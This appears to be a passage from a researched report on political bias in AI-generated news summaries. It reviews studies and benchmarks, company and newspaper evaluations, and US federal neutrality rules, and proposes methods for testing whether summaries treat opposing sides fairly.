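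Six political science students rated summaries by three of the 11 models. GPT-4o did best of the three and beat The Flip Side's own summaries on every measure. GPT-4o averaged 3.2 for how accurately it stated a side's position, and The Flip Side averaged 2.9. For the side's reasons, the ratings were 2.9 and 1.8. But GPT-4o's summaries were about twice as long, which gave them more room for reasons.

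Deas and McKeown conclude that all the models struggled to represent the intended side faithfully. Their conclusion rests largely on automatic scoring tools that may be unfair to one side. One of them, AlignScore, gave 94.4 out of 100 to a summary of the right's view of Attorney General William Barr's testimony and 0.8 to the matching summary of the left's view. The researchers saw no noticeable errors in either summary.

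A clearer problem is that every model drew most heavily on the first passage in the prompt. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3 did so least, but still more than the human writers. A summary of the opposition to the wage bill could therefore present the views of whichever opponent came first as those of the whole side. A developer can check for this by shuffling the passages and comparing the summaries.

*Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (Ri, Deas and McKeown, 2025) tested ways to improve these one-sided summaries. Human annotators listed the key points in the articles and in each summary. Coverage is the share of the articles' points that the summary includes, and faithfulness is the share of the summary's points that the articles support.

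| Method, using Llama-3.1-8B | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Write one summary | 35% | 64% |
| Write nine and keep the best (reranking) | 41% | 67% |
| Train the model to prefer the higher-ranked summaries | 44% | 72% |

In reranking, a second model scores the nine drafts for coverage and faithfulness. The last method uses those scores to train the first model, so people don't have to label any examples. Having several copies of a model debate, or one revise its own work, helped much less. Even the best method included an average of only 1.7 key points and left out 2.5. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model from 2024, and current models would probably do better.

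Reranking works only as well as the scoring. In a separate test, a small language model that rated faithfulness picked the better of two summaries 54% of the time (guessing would get 50%), while AlignScore picked it 77% of the time. AlignScore can therefore still help to choose between drafts for one side, even though it misjudged the Barr summaries, but it shouldn't be used to decide which side got the more faithful summary.

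### Merged or paired

A merged summary can erase a real disagreement, while a pair can exaggerate one. Suppose a system uses each format for the wage bill:

| Format | Possible summary | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | The senate will vote Tuesday on a $20 minimum wage. The bill has drawn both support and criticism. | The reader doesn't learn why anyone supports or opposes it |
| Paired | The left says the bill will rescue struggling families. The right says it will destroy small businesses. | The reader doesn't learn that both sides accept the budget office's estimates of raises and job losses, or that each side has internal disagreements |

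The church, midterm and travel-ban examples show that merging can fail in this way. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) warns that models summarizing conflicting research may also drift toward a consensus that the sources don't support. Huang and colleagues found in *When Bigger Isn't Better* that giving the model equal numbers of articles from each side doesn't guarantee a balanced merged text either.

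Paired summaries can suggest a dispute where there is none. For PoliSum's entry on the Hollywood strike, The Flip Side wrote that the left supported the strikers because AI threatens many workers' jobs, and that the right blamed Hollywood's troubles on its "embrace of leftist politics". One person could believe both claims, because they address different questions. The format also presents the views of about five commentators as what "the right argues". PoliSum can't show how models handle agreement, because it leaves out issues that don't have a separate summary for each side, and those are mostly issues on which the parties largely agree.

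A model may also soften both summaries in a pair. Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, asked nine models for faithful, centrist, left-wing and right-wing summaries and found that the models generally leaned toward centrist framing. Softened summaries would be less likely to exaggerate the dispute, but they might not give either side's best case.

*AutoJourn* produces both formats from online discussions. The merged summaries scored 85.7 for fluency on the writing tool Grammarly, and the two separate summaries, placed one after the other, scored 88.1. The difference is within the margin of error, so merging didn't make the text read better. None of these studies tested which format gives readers a more accurate idea of the dispute. That would be the best basis for choosing between them.

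Some newer prompts combine the two formats. The one in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* tells the model to build the summary around the facts the articles share, state each once, and then add details and partisan angles that only some articles contain. *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization using LLMs and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) groups related information, marks the groups that contain contradictory claims, and tells the model to acknowledge those conflicts. That instruction addresses the main weakness of merging, but a model could comply by writing only that "accounts differ". The conflict-preserving prompt in *The Rashomon Wikipedia* is stricter because it forbids the model to resolve the dispute. This suits disputes about values but would create false balance if one source were clearly wrong about a fact.

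For the wage bill, a combined summary would give the date of the vote and both budget estimates once. It would then report that the bill's sponsor considers the raises worth the lost jobs, and that the senator leading the opposition disagrees because the least experienced workers would lose their jobs. If some opponents would accept a $17 minimum, the summary would report that in a separate sentence. Naming the speakers instead of "the left" and "the right" takes no more space, and it avoids attributing one senator's argument to everyone on that side.

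## Testing whether summaries are neutral

A balanced set of articles may not produce a balanced summary. Huang and colleagues tested this in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, using 13 open models and FairNews, a dataset of 742 American news articles on 181 events. Every event has at least one article each from outlets rated left, center and right. The summaries scored as far from balanced, though some of the imbalance may come from the scoring software.

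### Balanced articles, lopsided scores

To build FairNews, the researchers took articles from an existing collection, grouped those that appeared within three days of one another and used similar words, and labeled each with AllSides' rating of its outlet. Models from three families (Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5) then merged each group into one summary. Besides the equality gap and the distance from the articles' mix, the researchers measured three things:

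- Neutral tone: the share of sentences that are neither positive nor negative about the person or group they mention.
- Coverage of names: the share of the people, organizations and places in the articles that also appear in the summary.
- Preserved sentiment: how closely the summary's tone toward the two most frequently mentioned names matches the articles' tone.

In the main test of political lean, each event had equal numbers of left, center and right articles, so a balanced summary should have scored about 33% for each lean. The table shows the smallest, a mid-sized and the largest model from each family. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

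| Model | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 41.4% | 21.1% | 37.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.8% | 18.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25.1% | 9.3% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3 1B | 30.7% | 19.9% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.2% | 6.8% | 54.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 38.2% | 5.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 54.1% | 6.5% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.0% | 8.2% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 26.6% | 22.3% | 51.1% |
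| Average of all 13 models | 37.5% | 10.8% | 51.7% |

Center content ranged from 4 to 22% and right-leaning content from 38 to 66%. Ten of the 13 models scored further right than left. The three exceptions were among the smaller models.

The low center scores may come from the classifier, the program that labels text as left, center or right. A sentence such as "The senate will vote on Tuesday" has no lean, but the classifier still has to assign it a label. Suppose a summary is one-third left, one-third center and one-third right, and the classifier correctly labels only 20% of the center sentences and wrongly labels 5% of the others as center. The measured center share would be 0.2 × 33.3% + 0.05 × 66.7%, or 10%, which is close to the average in the table. The classifier might also score the original articles at 11% center, in which case the models would have added no slant.

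Two of the measures also conflict in a way that the summaries alone can't easily explain. In 75 of the 181 events, there are exactly three articles, one from each group, so equal and proportional shares require the same summary. Yet in all three families, the model with the smallest equality gap was also the furthest from the articles' mix. The difference between the measures, one of which scores single sentences and the other the whole text, is a more likely cause than the trade-off the researchers see between two kinds of fairness.

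This also weakens the finding that mid-sized models were the fairest, which depends on combining all five measures. Qwen2.5 72B had the most neutral tone and the smallest equality gap in its family, but also the greatest distance from the articles' mix, so its rank depends on which measure counts most. It is safer to conclude only that a larger model isn't automatically fairer. All 13 models are far weaker than the best systems of late 2026.

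Putting the left, center or right article first, rather than ordering the articles randomly, made no statistically significant difference in any of the 195 comparisons. Deas and McKeown, by contrast, found that models drew most heavily on the first passage they received. Both findings can be true, because a summary may take more facts from the first article without its overall lean changing enough for the classifier to detect.

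### What fairness prompts changed

Huang and colleagues then tried four prompts meant to make the summaries fairer. One told the model to separate facts from opinions and represent different perspectives, another gave it the role of an unbiased assistant, and a third listed steps for covering several viewpoints. The list of steps gave the most consistent results. None of the prompts did much to preserve the articles' tone toward particular people.

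The prompts also tended to reduce the range of names in a summary. Even with the plain prompt, the models mentioned only 7 to 10% of the people, organizations and places in the articles. The further loss was slight, but a model prompted to sound fair may drop a café owner or a local union branch and keep the two party leaders.

The fourth prompt gave each article's publisher and political lean. It produced the largest gain in neutral tone and the largest fall in ROUGE-1, a score for how many words a summary shares with its sources. Replacing a loaded word with a neutral one also lowers this score, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean the summaries were worse. The reported fall is oddly uniform, at 0.037 or 0.038 for nearly every Llama and Qwen model in every article order. Someone should repeat the test before developers rely on its results.

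A summary can be calmer than its source articles and still be more one-sided. In one FairNews example, a judge had sent Paul Manafort, Trump's former campaign chairman, to jail before his trial. Trump's lawyer Rudy Giuliani said that jail was for someone "trying to kill witnesses, not just talking to witnesses". The summary said only that Giuliani considered Manafort's actions not severe enough for imprisonment. The share of neutral sentences rose from 38% in the articles to 44% in the summary, so a test that measured only tone would have shown an improvement, but the share of right-leaning content rose from 33% to 56%.

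Kaeberlein and Alikhani (2025), in *How LLMs Influence Perceived Bias in Journalism*, found a similar problem when people compared human-written articles with AI-edited and AI-generated ones. The models rarely introduced new bias, but on sensitive human rights subjects their measured writing could leave out relevant voices and make misinformation more convincing. Automated bias detection missed some patterns that people noticed.

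### When AllSides supplies both the labels and the grader

FairNews depends on AllSides as heavily as the studies of merged summaries do. Its articles and the classifier's training articles all carry AllSides' labels, so the test can't reveal a mistake in where AllSides puts the center.

Suppose AllSides moved Reuters, which is close to the border, from Center to Lean Left. FairNews merges Lean Left with Left, so every Reuters article would then count as left. A classifier trained on the new labels would learn to treat Reuters' style as left-leaning. It would then label a summary written exactly like a Reuters report as left instead of center, even though the summary hadn't changed.

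A different grader can reverse the result. Kennedy and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro grade summaries of single articles, and it rated most of the ones it misjudged as centrist. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. In FairNews, the model's summaries scored 54% right-leaning although nobody had asked for a slant. When Kennedy and colleagues asked their open models for right-wing summaries, Gemini 3 Pro rated at most 17% of any model's summaries right-wing. The tasks also differed, since FairNews merged several articles into each summary, but the graders probably explain much of this large gap.

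Neither grader is a reliable standard. Kennedy and colleagues also had nine models, including Gemini 3 Pro, label 12,000 articles as left, center or right. The best model matched AllSides' labels 48% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Either the models are poor judges of political lean, or many of the articles don't show the lean AllSides assigned to them.

A grader trained on judgments of individual articles, without AllSides labels, would at least avoid this circularity. In *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on experts' ratings and used it to score about a million articles that roughly 100 leading American outlets published in 2019. The experts may have their own bias, but a developer could score the same summaries with a model trained on their ratings and with the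 AllSides-trained classifier, then check whether both sets of scores tilt the same way.

### Why other studies found a tilt to the left

Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024), in *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral*, found a tilt toward Democrats. They collected 20,344 articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. Four models summarized each article three times: with no political instruction, from a pro-Democratic perspective and from a pro-Republican one. The researchers then trained one classifier to tell the ordinary summaries from the pro-Democratic ones and another to tell them from the pro-Republican ones, and subtracted the second classifier's accuracy from the first's:

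P = accuracy (Democratic vs. ordinary) − accuracy (Republican vs. ordinary)

If the classifiers are right 55% and 60% of the time, P is −5 percentage points. The ordinary summaries are then harder to distinguish from the Democratic ones, so they are presumably more similar to them.

The average was −2.8 points. LLaMA-7B had the strongest tilt, at −4.9, and Vicuna-7B had almost none. The largest tilt on any one subject was −9.5, for PaLM 2 on guns, where Vicuna-7B scored +1.3, a slight tilt toward Republicans.

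This method avoids AllSides' labels, but it compares each model's ordinary summaries with partisan ones written by the same model. If a model exaggerates when it writes for Republicans, its ordinary summaries will seem Democratic by comparison even if they are neutral. The articles also came from Google News, which earlier audits found to favor left-leaning outlets, so a faithful summary could reflect that lean. The tilt is also small. On average, the classifiers could tell a model's ordinary summaries from its partisan ones only 55 to 58% of the time, when guessing would get 50%.

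Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, found even less slant. They had four models summarize center outlets' reports on 1,018 political events, then checked whether the summaries were more similar to left-wing or right-wing coverage of the same events. Most summaries were about equally similar to both. Gemini's were slightly closer to right-wing coverage than the other models', but the models differed by at most 0.005 on a similarity scale that runs up to 1.

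The studies of summaries differ in their models, tasks and graders, so their results don't contradict one another as directly as they seem to:

| Study | Models | Task | What judged the lean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 13 open models | Merge several articles | Classifier trained on AllSides labels | Little center content, most models further right than left |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Nine open and commercial models | Summarize one article | Gemini 3 Pro | Drift toward the center |
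| Vijay and colleagues | LLaMA-7B, Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B, PaLM 2 | Summarize one article | Similarity to the model's own partisan summaries | Small tilt toward Democrats |
| Zhang, Mao and Cambria | Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT | Summarize one center report | Similarity to left and right coverage | Mostly neutral |

These results don't support a general claim that AI news summaries lean left or right. There is better evidence for the worry that models frame the news more than people do, in whatever direction. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) tested 27 systems using expert labels and a jury of language models. Summaries from several large models contained framing more often than human-written ones did, including on health and science.

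### Quotations that change sides

A score for overall lean doesn't show whether a text represents the people it quotes correctly. In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) had seven models write 10,850 news articles on 31 subjects, including the minimum wage. For each article, the model received ten short interview statements from invented people, of which one to nine were left-leaning and the rest right-leaning. GPT-4o then compared each quoted person's original position with their position in the article. Depending on the model, 33 to 38% of the quotations reversed the speaker's stance. One article presented an interviewee named Hannah, whose statement was right-leaning, as a supporter of left-leaning policies.

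Yoo and Shin told the models to play a reporter who doesn't aim for neutrality and may rewrite statements to fit a position, so this isn't the error rate of ordinary news summaries. But they also required exact quotations to be word for word, and the reversals still happened. Asking a model for "the case against the wage bill" also pressures it to alter quotations, though less strongly, so developers shouldn't rely on an instruction alone to keep quotations accurate.

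The direction of the reversals varied by model. A version of Qwen trained on DeepSeek-R1's output made right-leaning speakers appear left-leaning in 67% of its reversals, compared with 52% for GPT-4o.

In the same study, only 11% of articles were neutral when the model received five statements from each side. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an article counts as neutral only if its points for the headline, quotations and conclusion add up to exactly zero. An article with a neutral headline and conclusion that accurately quotes three people on the left and two on the right scores −1 and counts as left-leaning.

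Yoo and Shin also found that a model's stated opinions poorly predict the slant of the news it writes. When they asked GPT-4o to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement, it chose the left-leaning one 98% of the time, but 49% of its articles leaned left and 47% leaned right. The best-known tests of political bias in AI ask for opinions or short answers, so they may be weak evidence of how neutrally a model summarizes supplied articles.

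### Tests of chat answers

In the largest test with human judges, Westwood, Hall and Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models and showed the answers in pairs, without the models' names, to 10,007 Americans. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). People saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. On 18 of the 30 questions, participants judged nearly all the models' answers to be left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business.

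People in both parties agreed, so Republican suspicion of AI is unlikely to explain this finding. Most of the questions were about values, so people probably weren't mistaking established facts for left-wing opinion either. When asked to take a neutral stance, the models gave more ambivalent answers, which people saw as more neutral.

Readers who haven't seen the articles, though, can judge whether a summary of the wage bill sounds fair, but not whether it left out the best argument against the bill. A calmly worded summary that omits one side's best argument could therefore get an excellent score from them.

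In a newer test, *The Washington Post* put political questions to the models behind six chatbots (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Answers were limited to 30 words, according to AInauten's summary of the same title. GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one, while Gemini 3.1 Pro included both sides in more than 90%. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of answers and both sides in 57%. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones.

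The 30-word limit may have pushed some models to pick a side, but it can't fully explain the results, because Gemini usually fitted both sides in. Counting answers that include both sides would also reward false balance on factual questions, such as whether vaccines cause autism.

### Evaluations by AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have also published evaluations of political bias, but both tested chat answers rather than news summaries. OpenAI's, from October 2025, uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from liberal to conservative. A language model grades the answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side. OpenAI found the most bias when questions were emotionally charged, especially when they leaned left.

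MRC Free Speech America (2025), part of the conservative Media Research Center, objected that its own neutral questions had also produced biased answers. In one, it asked whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for the 2025 government shutdown and required a one-word answer, followed by an explanation. The wording favors neither party, but the format rules out an answer that describes the dispute. A chatbot that consistently named one party in this format might still summarize articles about the shutdown fairly.

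Anthropic's November 2025 evaluation gives a model the same task from opposite political positions and checks whether it helps both equally. eWeek's *Anthropic* reports that GPT-5 scored 89% for even-handedness and Llama 4 scored 66%. A separate score measures the share of answers that acknowledge opposing views, which was 46% for Claude Opus 4.1, 34% for Grok 4 and 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The second score matters more for news. A model can be perfectly even-handed by writing each user an equally good one-sided essay, but a reader who asks once about the wage bill sees only one of those essays. Anthropic used a Claude model as the grader, which could favor Claude's style, but published the questions and grading instructions so outsiders can repeat the test with another grader.

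### The federal neutrality rule

Companies that sell AI to the U.S. government have another reason to publish such tests. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order that allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. Schaul reports that the order made Democrats fear AI would start tilting to the right.

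In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal purchasing, issued guidance requiring agencies to ask vendors for an acceptable-use policy, documentation of the model (such as its training, known risks and test scores), user guides, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Under the order, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive details such as a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. Neither the order nor the guidance prescribes a particular neutrality test or passing score.

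The rule is therefore mainly about disclosure. A vendor could satisfy much of it by publishing its instructions to the model and the results of an evaluation like OpenAI's, even if nobody had tested how the product summarizes news. Disclosure is still useful. In *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), Ceren Budak, who led the study of Fox News and *The New York Times*, says it would help users to know which values companies build into their systems. For a news summarizer, disclosure should include how it chooses sources and divides space between positions.

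### What a sound test would contain

A good test would vary the articles and keep the question the same. For the wage bill, the system could summarize five articles by supporters and one by an opponent, then one by a supporter and five by opponents, with arguments of similar quality in each set. Human readers would measure the space for each position. The tilt is the difference between how the system treats the two majorities:

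Tilt = supporters' share when they have five articles − opponents' share when they have five

If supporters get 80% of the space in the first summary and opponents get 70% in the second, the system favors supporters by 10 percentage points. This comparison works whether the system is meant to give each side equal or proportional space. Yoo and Shin made a similar comparison with minorities. The DeepSeek-trained model wrote left-leaning articles from mostly right-leaning statements more often than the reverse, by 25 points, while GPT-4o showed almost no difference.

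If software grades the summaries, it should also grade the source articles and some human-written summaries, to show how much of any measured tilt comes from the software. The test also needs about 800 events to reliably detect a real split in which 55% of summaries favor one side and 45% favor the other. With 181 events, as in FairNews, a share near 50% has a margin of error of about seven points.

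Testers should run the model on each set of articles again with the outlets' names swapped. Dai and colleagues swapped names this way but tested only which articles models cite. Park and Kim examined how outlet names affect news summaries.

The human raters should come from every camp in the dispute, including people who want a lower minimum wage than the bill proposes. They should read the articles first, so they can notice omissions, and then say whether the summary states their own position in a way they would accept. The developer should report each group's ratings separately. If supporters give a summary 4.8 out of 5 and opponents give it 2.2, the average is 3.5, the same as if both groups had rated it 3.5.

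Checking quotations takes two steps. A program can search the articles for every quoted passage and flag any that doesn't match word for word. A person or a second model then has to check that the summary gives the speaker the same position as the article does, because an exact quotation can mislead if the summary leaves out what follows. For example, a senator might say, "I support higher wages, but this bill would close restaurants." A summary that quotes only the first four words would pass the program's check but wrongly present the senator as a supporter of the bill.

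Finally, the test should include questions with known answers, so that a system can't get a perfect score by treating every claim as disputed. One set of articles could include the false claim that vaccines cause autism, and a summary that left the matter open would fail. Other questions could change only the political wording. *PolBiX* (Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues, 2025) pairs German claims that state the same facts in more flattering or more hostile words, to test whether models judge them consistently. A news test could do the same with the budget office's report, calling the 15,000 lost jobs "job losses" in one version and "destroyed livelihoods" in the other. Both summaries should give the same figure and attribute it to the budget office.
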